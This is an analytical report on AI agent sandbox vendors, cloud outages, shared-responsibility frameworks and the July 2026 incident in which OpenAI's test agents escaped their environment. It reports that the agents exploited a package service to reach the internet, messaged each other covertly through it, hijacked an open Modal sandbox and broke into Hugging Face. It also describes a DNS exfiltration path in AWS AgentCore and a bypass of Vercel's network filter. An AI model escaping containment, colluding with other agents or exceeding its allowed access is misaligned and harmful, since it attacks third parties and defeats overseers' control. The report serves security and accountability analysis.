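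On August 20, 2026, E2B's sandboxes were slow to start and a small number failed to resume. E2B traced the problem to Google Cloud. IsDown's *Elevated error rates for sandbox operations* (2026) dates the incident.

Together, these incidents suggest that the large host clouds mostly fail separately. Microsoft's cloud had a serious outage nine days after AWS's, and Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD outages* attributes it to a different cause, an accidental configuration change. A customer that could run its agents on either cloud would have had somewhere to run them during both outages, while one that switched from AWS to Microsoft after the first would have been affected by the second.

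The outage is weaker evidence about safety. It stopped services from working, and an agent that can't start does no harm. An escape through a shared flaw would be a different kind of failure, and none has yet hit several sandbox vendors at once. An outage could still make agents less safe if customers respond by running them without a sandbox. TanStack's *Providers*, the guide to a programming toolkit, describes how a developer can swap sandbox providers without changing the rest of the setup. One option is to run the agent directly on the developer's machine with no isolation, which TanStack recommends only for trusted code and development.

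Irregular's configuration error affected several competing model developers. It is the closest thing to a shared containment failure, though Irregular is an evaluator and not a sandbox vendor.

### Who paid for the outage

Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Financial losses of US companies | $500 million to $650 million |
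| CyberCube | Losses that insurers would cover, worldwide | $38 million to $581 million |

Parametrix and CyberCube model technology risks for insurers. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) and Carrier Management (2025) report their figures for the AWS outage. The top of CyberCube's range is 15 times the bottom, so even specialists knew little about the insured loss a few days after the outage. Parametrix told Artemis, an insurance publication, that the outage may have cost billions in lost opportunity and downtime but was not big enough to count as a catastrophe for insurers. CyberCube likewise considered it well within what insurers expect.

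AWS compensates customers for downtime with service credits, which are discounts on their bills. Under its standard terms for API Gateway, a service that handles requests between programs, customers get a 25 percent credit if the service is available for at least 95 percent but less than 99 percent of a month. An outage of 14 and a half hours in October leaves availability at about 98 percent. A customer who paid $10,000 for the service that month, and lost it for the whole outage, could claim $2,500. If the same customer lost $200,000 in sales, the credit would cover just over 1 percent of the loss.

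Customers don't necessarily receive service credits automatically. For one of its security products, AWS requires a claim by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, with logs that document the errors. *Conducting a health check on cloud based supplier agreements* (Nixon Peabody, 2025) warns that credits rarely cover the damage from an outage of several hours, and that some contracts make them the customer's only remedy. Insurance may not cover the remaining loss, because policies often have a waiting period before cover begins, according to *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025). The article also reports that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better terms with AWS.

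AWS has not published how much it paid in credits. If the amount was anything like the one in the example, customers, insurers and the people who couldn't use their bank or messaging app bore most of the loss.

### The monoculture argument

The worry about shared software is much older than AI agents. In September 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about the dominance of Microsoft Windows. The paper compared this dominance to a farming monoculture, where one disease can destroy a whole crop because every plant is susceptible. When nearly all computers run the same system, one flaw exposes nearly all of them, and attackers have good reason to look for flaws in that system first.

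Geer and his co-authors also argued that the market would not correct this, because Microsoft benefited from making its products hard to leave. It did so partly by tying them tightly together, which made them more complex and harder to secure. They proposed that governments push for diversity, so that no operating system would run on more than half the computers in a critical industry. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and critics held that against it. The paper came out a few weeks after the Blaster worm had spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows machines using a single flaw.

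Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider gave the most useful reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They pointed out that many attacks exploit bad configuration, and that an organisation can configure one kind of system well more easily than five. For attacks on the software itself, they recommended automated diversity, which randomises the memory layout of each copy of a program without changing what the program does. An attack built for one copy then often fails on another. This gives some of the protection of diversity without having to maintain several different systems.

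Both arguments apply to sandboxes, but to different failures. Most of the failures in the 2026 incidents involved network settings and credentials. Birman and Schneider's point about configuration is strong for these failures, because a few vendors with carefully chosen defaults would probably serve customers better than a hundred companies that each write their own network rules. But careless defaults are also a concern, because a large vendor spreads them just as widely as careful ones.

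Geer's argument is stronger for the isolation boundary. Random memory layouts make many attacks harder, but they don't help against a logic error that every copy of the software shares. Layers that have little in common, such as gVisor and the host's kernel, defend better against such errors. A single vendor can have this kind of diversity, while five vendors who all use Firecracker in the same way may not.

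### Reasons to worry less

Modal, Daytona and E2B all began selling sandboxes to agent builders within the last few years, and toolkits like TanStack's make it easier for customers to switch vendors. A vendor with a poor security record could lose its customers quickly if they found out about it. It is unclear whether that threat makes vendors spend enough on isolation.

Large buyers also avoid relying on one supplier. Modal and Daytona both list Cognition as a customer. OpenAI rents from Daytona and has agreed to buy Ona. Customers who want more control can run the vendor's software on machines they choose, as Daytona's *Bring Your Own Compute (BYOC)* and E2B both describe. In Daytona's version, its systems still manage the sandboxes, so the customer replaces the host cloud but still depends on Daytona.

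One argument for concentration is that an expert supplier can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. The Blaster worm spread in August 2003 because so many computer owners hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released weeks earlier. In a hosted sandbox service, the vendor installs the fix, and customers may never know there was a flaw. AWS did something similar after its outage. It switched off the faulty DNS automation in every region while it prepared a repair, rather than waiting for another region to fail.

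The same power can spread a mistake. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through the channel it used to protect its customers quickly, and Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Suppliers can reduce this danger by installing each update on a small share of machines first, but that delays the repair for the rest, leaving them exposed when attackers already know about the flaw.

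A supplier can also centrally repair only the machines it runs. If someone finds a serious flaw in Firecracker, Amazon can fix its own services, and E2B can fix its hosted service and the clusters it manages in customers' accounts. But E2B also lets customers host the software themselves, and those customers have to notice the fix and install it, much as Windows users did in 2003. Hosting it themselves makes them independent of E2B's mistakes and Google's outages, but they still run the same isolation software as everyone else and may be the last to repair it.

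## How responsibility is divided between vendor and customer

Cloud companies use a document called a shared-responsibility model to divide security tasks, such as fixing a flaw in Firecracker, between themselves and their customers. In 2026, two industry groups published versions of this model for AI agents.

The division is clearest for isolation, which is the vendor's responsibility, and much less clear for outbound network control. Vendors can also change this division by rewriting their documentation, as AWS did after researchers found that one of its products was less isolated than advertised.

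### Dividing tasks and sharing liability

"Shared responsibility" is very different from joint liability, although the terms sound similar. Parties with joint liability owe compensation for the same harm. Under one form, joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them. If a clinic and its sandbox vendor were jointly and severally liable for $1 million of harm to patients, the patients could collect the full amount from the vendor, even if the clinic had gone bankrupt. The vendor could then try to recover the clinic's share.

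A shared-responsibility model gives the patients no such claim. It lists who should do what, so that neither side assumes the other is doing a task. If the clinic never set a network rule, the list may show that this was the clinic's job, but it doesn't determine who owes the patients money. It can still matter in a dispute if a contract adopts it or a court treats it as evidence of normal practice.

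### The original cloud version

Cloud companies commonly describe the division as security "of" the cloud, which is the provider's job, and security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. In *The shared responsibility model for cloud security*, Kamp explains that the first phrase refers to the underlying infrastructure. The second covers what the customer puts on it.

The division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to update its operating system. On a managed platform, the provider updates the operating system and the customer supplies only a program. With finished software, such as web-based email, the provider runs the program too.

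| Task | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Mostly the customer | Provider |
| Data and user access | Customer | Customer | Customer |

According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers are always responsible for their data, their accounts, the devices they connect from, and decisions about who gets access.

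An agent sandbox is closest to a managed platform. The vendor maintains the isolation boundary, while the customer chooses the files, programs and network rules. But the division can change for the same product depending on where it runs. When E2B runs its sandboxes in a customer's own AWS account, the customer also has to secure that account.

### Why agents strain the model

SoftwareOne (2026), a consultancy, argues that dividing responsibility worked for cloud services because their layers were separable. Each layer had an owner, and the handover points were clear enough to write into a contract. This division took years to work out, and SoftwareOne thinks agents disrupt it because the agent itself now acts.

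The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. The vendor has to repair a flaw in the kernel that separates two customers, whether a person or an agent wrote the code that exploits it. Responsibility for prompt injection is harder to assign because different parties control the model, the agent's permissions and the network rules, which all play a part, as in the clinic's case.

Microsoft leaves most of this problem to the customer. It takes responsibility for its AI infrastructure, model hosting and platform-level safeguards. Customers have to protect sensitive data and reduce the risk of prompt injection. That seems hard on a customer such as a clinic, which can restrict its agent's access but can't retrain the model.

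### CoSAI's five layers

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS Open, and CoSAI's governing board approved it in May.

| Layer | What it covers | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, staff training and legal compliance | The organisation using the AI |
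| AI Information | Which data the system may use, and how | The organisation using the AI; the model developer |
| AI Application | The agent's software, tools and safeguards | The application's developer; the provider of the agent platform |
| AI Platform | Computing power and the environments agents run in | The cloud or platform provider; the model developer |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model developer |

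CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. A layer can have two accountable parties because it contains many activities. CoSAI distinguishes the responsible party, which does the work, from the accountable party, which answers for whether it gets done.

CoSAI illustrates the scheme with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model developer is accountable for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application's developer should have checked the inputs and restricted the chatbot's access to data. The organisation using the chatbot should have decided which data it needed. This is fairer to the clinic than Microsoft's short version because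 it holds the model developer accountable for part of the problem.

None of CoSAI's eight kinds of participant is a sandbox vendor, and a sandbox vendor's work falls under two of them:

- **AI platform providers** supply infrastructure and computing power. They have to secure it, isolate the environments in which agents run and give notice of incidents on the platform.
- **Agentic platform and framework providers** supply the software that lets agents plan and use tools. They have to ensure "framework security and sandboxing", and have the primary responsibility for safety controls when an agent uses a tool.

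Modal and E2B look most like platform providers, but sandboxing, which they sell, is on the other list. If a customer runs one company's agent framework in another company's sandbox, each supplier has some basis for saying the other is accountable for sandboxing.

CoSAI also makes accountability depend on how closely people supervise the agent. It ranks autonomy from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves the agent's plans or actively monitors its work, and the application's developer is accountable for its behaviour. At levels 4 and 5, the developer and the agent platform's provider share that accountability, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party.

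### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, released its own version in June. The CSA's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on its AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 control objectives, which are security results that someone has to achieve, such as keeping reliable logs. The matrix distributes them across five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer.

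CSA designed the matrix for AI services in general. Agents can also act on their own, delegate work to other agents, keep memories between tasks and use tools that belong to other organisations. Agent 3SRM therefore maps control ownership to a ten-layer description of an agent system and identifies gaps specific to agents.

A sandbox vendor is best described as a cloud service provider, since it rents out computing environments. A vendor that also runs the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls could be an orchestrated service provider too.

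Agent 3SRM's most distinctive idea is the Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. If the agent hands work to other agents, accountability still traces back to the owner. For an agent in a rented sandbox, the natural owner is the customer, who decides what the agent may do. A safer sandbox would reduce the customer's risk, but the customer would still be accountable for the agent's actions.

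### A coding agent in a rented sandbox

Suppose a payroll software company builds a coding agent around another company's model and runs it in a sandbox from a specialist vendor. The sandbox holds a copy of the payroll company's source code repository. The agent has a key for submitting changes and needs internet access to install packages.

In CoSAI's terms, the payroll company is both the application's developer and the organisation using the AI. If the vendor is a platform provider, CoSAI's lists divide the main tasks like this:

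| Task | The vendor | The payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keep each customer's containers and resources separate | Configure the sandbox |
| Outbound network control | No task by this name | Design limits on the agent's tools and access |
| Credentials | Provide the means to manage identity and access | Answer for who and what gets access |
| Logging | Provide settings for how long to keep logs | Record the agent's actions and set the retention period |
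| Incident notice | Give notice of platform incidents and define service levels for them | Maintain a plan for responding to incidents |

**Isolation** is the easiest task to assign. If a flaw in the boundary lets another customer read the payroll company's source code, the vendor is accountable under CoSAI's scheme. Under the most natural reading of CSA's roles, the cloud service provider is also responsible for isolation.

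The two schemes differ more when the agent itself breaks out of the sandbox and attacks a third party. Under CoSAI's scheme, the vendor is accountable for the flaw that let the agent out, while under CSA's, the Agent Owner is accountable for what the agent did next. Both can be true at once, but a victim looking for a single accountable company would get a different answer under each scheme.

Outbound network control is the biggest gap in CoSAI's lists. The payroll company has to design the agent's access limits, and the vendor has to supply secure infrastructure, but CoSAI doesn't say who provides the network filter or chooses its default setting. If a planted instruction makes the agent upload the repository to a stranger, most of the accountability falls on the payroll company and some on the model developer. The vendor has no clear share, even if it left the network open by default.

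Vendors differ in how much of the network filtering they leave to the customer. Vercel builds a filter into its sandboxes, but its default policy allows unrestricted internet access. For AgentCore, a set of AWS services for running agents, AWS recommends adding a separate firewall product to control which domains an agent can contact, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes. AWS's sample design, *Network architecture*, combines several filters with two kinds of network log, and AWS warns that the domain filter doesn't stop one kind of connection. A payroll company with no network specialist would probably find Vercel's filter much easier to use, provided it knew to change the default.

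The division of responsibility is clearer for credentials. The vendor must provide ways to limit access, and the payroll company is responsible for how it uses them. Vercel and E2B offer to keep keys outside the sandbox, but CoSAI doesn't settle whether a vendor must offer this.

CoSAI lists many things to log, including each tool call, any human override and attempts to cross a boundary. The payroll company can log the tool calls itself, because its own software makes them. But the vendor's equipment blocks forbidden connections, so the company can't record those attempts unless the vendor provides the information, which CoSAI doesn't require vendors to do.

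CoSAI asks platform providers to give notice of incidents and to define service levels, but it sets no deadline. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for warning third parties whose systems an agent has attacked. A vendor may learn of such an attack before the customer does, for instance because the victim traces the traffic to the vendor's IP addresses and complains.

Under the autonomy levels, the agent is at level 3 while an engineer watches it, and the payroll company is accountable for its behaviour. If the company lets the same agent run overnight and only looks at exceptions, the agent is at level 4 and the provider of the agent platform shares the accountability. A sandbox vendor that counted as such a provider would become more accountable because its customer had reduced its supervision, even though the vendor's service had not changed and the vendor might not know about the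 reduction.

### AWS changes a description

The frameworks depend on everyone knowing what the vendor has promised to do. AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS service that gives agents a sandbox for running code, is a good test case because AWS changed what it promised.

AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* presents the tool as a way to work with internal data "without exposing sensitive data or compromising security". Customers choose how much network access the tool has. One option is Sandbox mode, which AWS's documentation originally described as "complete isolation" (quoted in Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*).

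The security company BeyondTrust found that this was wrong, because code in Sandbox mode could still send DNS queries, which look up internet addresses. Hostile code could use those queries to get data out, and BeyondTrust used invented records to demonstrate the problem. The flaw was not in the isolation boundary between customers. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives the following sequence.

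| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the open path to AWS |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS installs a first fix |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS decides against a fix and says it will change the documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
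| April 15, 2026 | AWS closes the path |

AWS's own pages confirm the new description. *Resource management* now lists only "limited external network access" for Sandbox mode, and *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* uses the same phrase for the option that customers select. The evidence for the April restriction comes from outside AWS, whose *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contain no entry for it in April or May. A practitioner who publishes at haitmg.pl ran the same tests in all three network modes and also found that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode.

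AWS had a reasonable case for calling the behaviour intended. It said in a statement, which BeyondTrust reproduces, that Sandbox mode needs DNS to connect to S3, AWS's storage service. BeyondTrust itself reports that S3 access was a key requirement for customers. AWS also offered a stricter option, VPC mode, which places the tool in a private network that the customer controls.

However, AWS rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 and had already tried a fix, which it withdrew. It then closed the path 30 days after BeyondTrust went public, having left it open for most of the previous six and a half months. This suggests that AWS could have kept S3 working without leaving the path open, though the withdrawn fix suggests that doing so took some effort.

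The new description gave customers more responsibility for network isolation, although the product stayed the same. A customer who believed the old description could leave isolation to AWS. Under the new one, a customer who needed complete isolation had to notice the change, move to VPC mode and set up its network rules. According to haitmg.pl, even VPC mode doesn't block this kind of traffic until the customer adds a filter. Correcting the documentation was better than leaving a false promise in place, but it made no difference to customers who had already chosen Sandbox mode and didn't reread the manual.

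The name "Sandbox mode" can mislead customers. AWS sells a service that checks whether customers have configured their systems properly, and a tool in Sandbox mode fails one of its rules, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, because the rule requires a private network setting.

Calling the behaviour intended also kept this problem out of CVE, a public catalogue where security flaws usually get a number that customers' security software can search for. According to haitmg.pl, the problem got no number because AWS had documented the behaviour. AWS (2026) did give a CVE number to another AgentCore flaw, which let a logged-in user bypass some of the security controls on an agent's tools. AWS fixed that flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. For a flaw in software that customers run themselves, AWS (2026) released a corrected version and told customers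 to upgrade.

How much damage the open path could do depended on the permissions each customer had given the tool. Access management is the customer's job in every version of the model, so AWS could fairly say that a customer with narrow permissions had little to lose. But AWS's starter toolkit came with default permissions, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes as including every file in the account's S3 storage and every password in its secrets manager. A customer who accepted these permissions was formally responsible for them, even though AWS had chosen them.

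### Vercel's filter

Vercel takes responsibility for DNS traffic, which AWS had left open. Its strictest policy blocks DNS along with everything else, and when a customer permits only certain domains, the same rules apply to DNS, as Tuttle explains. In an August 2026 bug bounty programme, Vercel counted bypassing this filter as a breach of its security boundary, even if the attacker did not escape the virtual machine. Vercel offered up to $50,000 for a critical flaw, while BeyondTrust's researcher received a $100 gift card for AWS's merchandise shop.

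Vercel's sandboxes run containers inside a virtual machine. Vercel offered no reward for escaping only from a container, because it considers the containers a convenience for developers. Customers can therefore see that the virtual machine is the barrier to rely on.

In October the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the filter that could let an agent get data past a customer's list of approved sites (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Because the flaw was in the vendor's layer, even a customer who had written a careful list could have lost data. An AgentCore customer, by contrast, could at least have chosen a stricter mode.

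The data left through a server the customer had approved, so the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman considers the leak very hard to patch for that reason. A customer could reduce the risk by approving fewer sites.

As of October 13, Vercel had no patch and had told AIR that it needed time to find one. Vercel doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. AIR sells AI security, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Vercel had not commented when Smalley's article appeared.

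Vercel didn't make a quick repair even though it was clearly responsible, and AWS closed its path while maintaining that nothing was wrong. The technical difficulty and the publicity may have mattered more than who was responsible. Still, Vercel's customers have a public statement that defeating the filter counts as a breach, which would help them argue that Vercel has to repair it.

### Documents that bind nobody

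Critics can object that providers write these models for their own benefit. CoSAI's contributors and reviewers include staff from Amazon, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Cisco, but none of the contributors or reviewers lists a specialist sandbox vendor or a consumer group as an employer. CoSAI leaves liability and enforcement to law, contracts and company policy, so a vendor that ignores the framework faces no penalty under it.

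Customers also do much of the work that these models create. In its guidance on the older cloud version, the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the burdens fall particularly on customers. The Alliance's *Cloud Security Services Management* adds that there is no standard understanding of how to put the model into practice, and that doing so is especially difficult for customers who know little about cloud security.

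Model developers and platform providers both helped to produce CoSAI's framework, but it makes developers accountable for their models' weakness to prompt injection and providers accountable for isolation, so the charge of self-interest is only partly fair. The framework's gaps are a more serious problem than its bias, because a vendor can follow every item on the list for platform providers and still leave its customers' sandboxes open to the whole internet.

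Supporters can reply that a common list is useful even if it isn't binding. Plerion explains that under CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, provider and customer should each implement, operate and audit their own part. CoSAI lists the minimum evidence a customer should request from a platform provider: an independent audit report, a penetration test summary, and commitments on handling incidents. A customer choosing between Modal and E2B can ask both for these documents and compare them.

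The parties can also make a list binding by putting it in their contract. CoSAI recommends this, and advises customers to also agree on remedies, since the framework provides none. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI suggests contract terms that make the agent platform's provider accountable for the outcomes of the agent's decisions. Only a large customer is likely to get a vendor to accept such terms.

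An audit can miss a problem that its checklist doesn't cover. In February 2026, AgentCore gained ISO certification and certification under STAR, CSA's assurance programme for cloud providers. AWS had already decided to leave the DNS path open, and BeyondTrust had not yet made it public. The certificates may well have been deserved, because an audit of a provider's general security practices doesn't test every sentence in a product's manual. An auditor working from CoSAI's list could have examined the isolation between customers and found nothing wrong, because the open path was a problem of outbound network control, which isn't on the list.

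## Who was responsible when an OpenAI agent used a Modal customer's sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a sandbox that a Modal customer had left open to the internet. Modal's isolation boundary held, so Modal kept its promise to its customers, but isolation did not stop the agents from using the sandbox to attack an outside company. OpenAI was best placed to prevent the harm. The customer could have kept the agents out of its sandbox with almost no effort, though that alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face.

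### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents had no direct internet access in OpenAI's test environment, but they could install software through a shared package service, which did have access. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They had also started using the service to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders handling security incidents did not understand its significance.

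On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the package service crashed, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and told JFrog, the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

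The agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw in the rebuilt service. Early press reports, including Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026), dated the escape to around July 9, but OpenAI's later report gives July 8.

### From the open sandbox to Hugging Face

On July 9, an agent searching for solutions to its test found a Modal customer's application. The application ran CyberGym, a related test, and let anyone submit code without a password. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent took control of the customer's sandbox, found nothing useful in it and kept it as a base for later attacks. Over the next four days, agents used it to relay traffic and publish what they had found.

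Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected to the tests, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models.

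Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out about its role only because its agents also attacked OpenAI. On July 19, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's research systems set off an alert. By July 20, investigators had connected that activity to Hugging Face, 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

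Modal's involvement became public on July 28, after Hugging Face had described a sandbox at an unnamed provider. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face then revised its account to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure.

### What Modal's boundary protected

Modal states that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agent used an application that a Modal customer had designed to run code from anyone on the internet. Its code ran in the customer's container, inside Modal's standard isolation boundary, and the incident affected no other customer's work. Customers can open a sandbox to strangers, but Modal says "this is never the default".

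OpenAI and Hugging Face both accept this account, though neither has published an independent examination of Modal's platform. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, also said the customer's code had a vulnerability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. So the customer had left the application open, and the application gave the agent more control than the customer intended.

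Modal's statement covers only traffic coming into a sandbox, but the agents also needed outgoing traffic, which Modal allows by default. It is not public whether this customer had set any outbound rules, but the agents could clearly reach many sites. Modal now recommends that public applications restrict outbound access to what they need, and an application that only tests submitted code probably needs very little.

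The isolation boundary separates one customer's code from another's on Modal's machines. The attack reached Hugging Face, which was not sharing those machines, as ordinary internet traffic. The boundary is not meant to stop such traffic, so even a perfect one would have made no difference. Protecting outsiders requires outbound network control or someone who notices the misuse, and CoSAI's framework does not clearly assign either to the vendor.

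### Responsibility in three senses

The three senses of "responsible" point to different companies here.

| Party | Could it have prevented the harm? | Did it have a contractual duty to? | Does it face legal liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by stopping the tests, closing the route out or watching the agents | Unclear; it was a Hugging Face customer | It faces a lawsuit and official inquiries |
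| Modal's customer | In part, by requiring a password and limiting outbound traffic | Probably not to Hugging Face | No public claim |
| Modal | In part, by limiting or detecting the misuse | It owed its customers isolation and provided it | No public claim |
| Hugging Face | Yes, by fixing its own weaknesses | To its own users, depending on its terms | No public claim |

OpenAI had the most chances to prevent the breach. It ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in its public products, which is defensible because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That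 estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the incident.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

**The customer** has not been publicly identified. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that he did not know who had set up the application, and that it had not been set up securely (via Claims Journal). Its owner may have had little reason to expect an attack, since the sandbox held nothing the agent was looking for.

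skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face conceded that a capable human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, which included unsafe handling of uploaded datasets, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slow. It still noticed the agents before OpenAI did.

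JFrog could also have prevented the escape by finding the flaws in its package software first. But OpenAI put the software within reach of agents whose task was to exploit flaws, and it restarted the tests one day after telling JFrog about the first serious one.

### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on the **least-cost avoider**, the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody else has to spend more to prevent the same accident.

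Modal's customer may not have been the least-cost avoider, even though adding a password takes a few minutes and securing a research environment takes a team of engineers. The test concerns the cost of preventing the accident, and a password on one sandbox might only have sent the agents elsewhere. In May, agents had already built their own relays on Hugging Face's hosting service, using credentials that other people had exposed. During the July attack, they also used an account at another company to store data.

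Suppose the intrusion did $10 million of harm, and compare two precautions. All the figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of preventing the harm | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer adds a password | $1,000 | 10% | $1 million |
| OpenAI keeps its tests paused until it has closed the route out | $500,000 | 90% | $9 million |

After costs, the password is worth $999,000 and the longer pause $8.5 million. Hugging Face called the sandbox the base for the whole campaign, so 10% may be too low. But even at 50%, the password would be worth about $5 million, less than the pause. Both precautions are worth taking, but only OpenAI's was likely to prevent the intrusion.

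OpenAI also had easier options than a long pause, such as extending its existing monitoring to these tests or giving the agents clearer instructions. According to OpenAI, using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software in a later experiment cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it used in July. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the prompt lacked a few sentences about staying within bounds.

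One could also argue that Hugging Face was responsible. Within days, it closed the weaknesses the agents had used, so the repairs were evidently feasible, and they protect it against any attacker who tries the same weaknesses. But Hugging Face would have had to find those particular weaknesses in advance, among all the others it might have had.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff reframed the test, proposing to ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That points more firmly to OpenAI, which knew how capable its agents were and had seen them take over its package service. The customer had no way of knowing that another company's agents were loose on the internet.

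### What Modal could have done

Modal could have warned the customer when it opened the application to the public, and again every month. This would have taken little effort and barely inconvenienced anyone. It might not have worked here, because this customer had deliberately built a public service. A more specific warning that strangers could run code in the sandbox and use it to contact the whole internet might have worked better.

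A stricter option would be to block outbound traffic from any sandbox that accepts code from strangers until its owner lists the addresses it needs. The agent could still have taken over the CyberGym application, but could not have used it to reach Hugging Face. Customers who run public coding lessons or demonstrations would have to list the sites their users need, and some of their services would break at first. Most other customers would notice no change. Modal can't always tell which applications are open, because a customer may check passwords in its own program, so some well-protected applications would be blocked by mistake.

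Detection would be the most expensive. Modal's published totals imply that it started about 13 million sandboxes a day between May and October 2026. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000, Modal's staff would have about 130 false alarms to check every day. They would struggle to tell an attack from normal work, since harmless agents also download code and contact unfamiliar sites. Closer inspection would mean looking at what customers' programs do, and customers with confidential data might object.

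Hugging Face recovered logs from the sandbox and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Modal has not said when it learned of the misuse or whether its own monitoring detected anything.

Of these options, the outbound block seems the most worthwhile, because it would mainly burden customers who let strangers run code. But it has the same weakness as the customer's password. If only Modal adopted it, an agent could look for an open sandbox at another vendor. Hugging Face would benefit much more if most vendors adopted it too.

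### Changes and outside checks

After the incident, OpenAI began requiring risky code from its models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. It also requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, whenever that model is trained or tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI withdrew the research model that had driven most of the attack, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on August 26.

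Modal has recommended controls to its customers but announced no change to its product.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the package service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so the agents could send messages using only the permissions they already had for installing software, even though each agent's computer was isolated.

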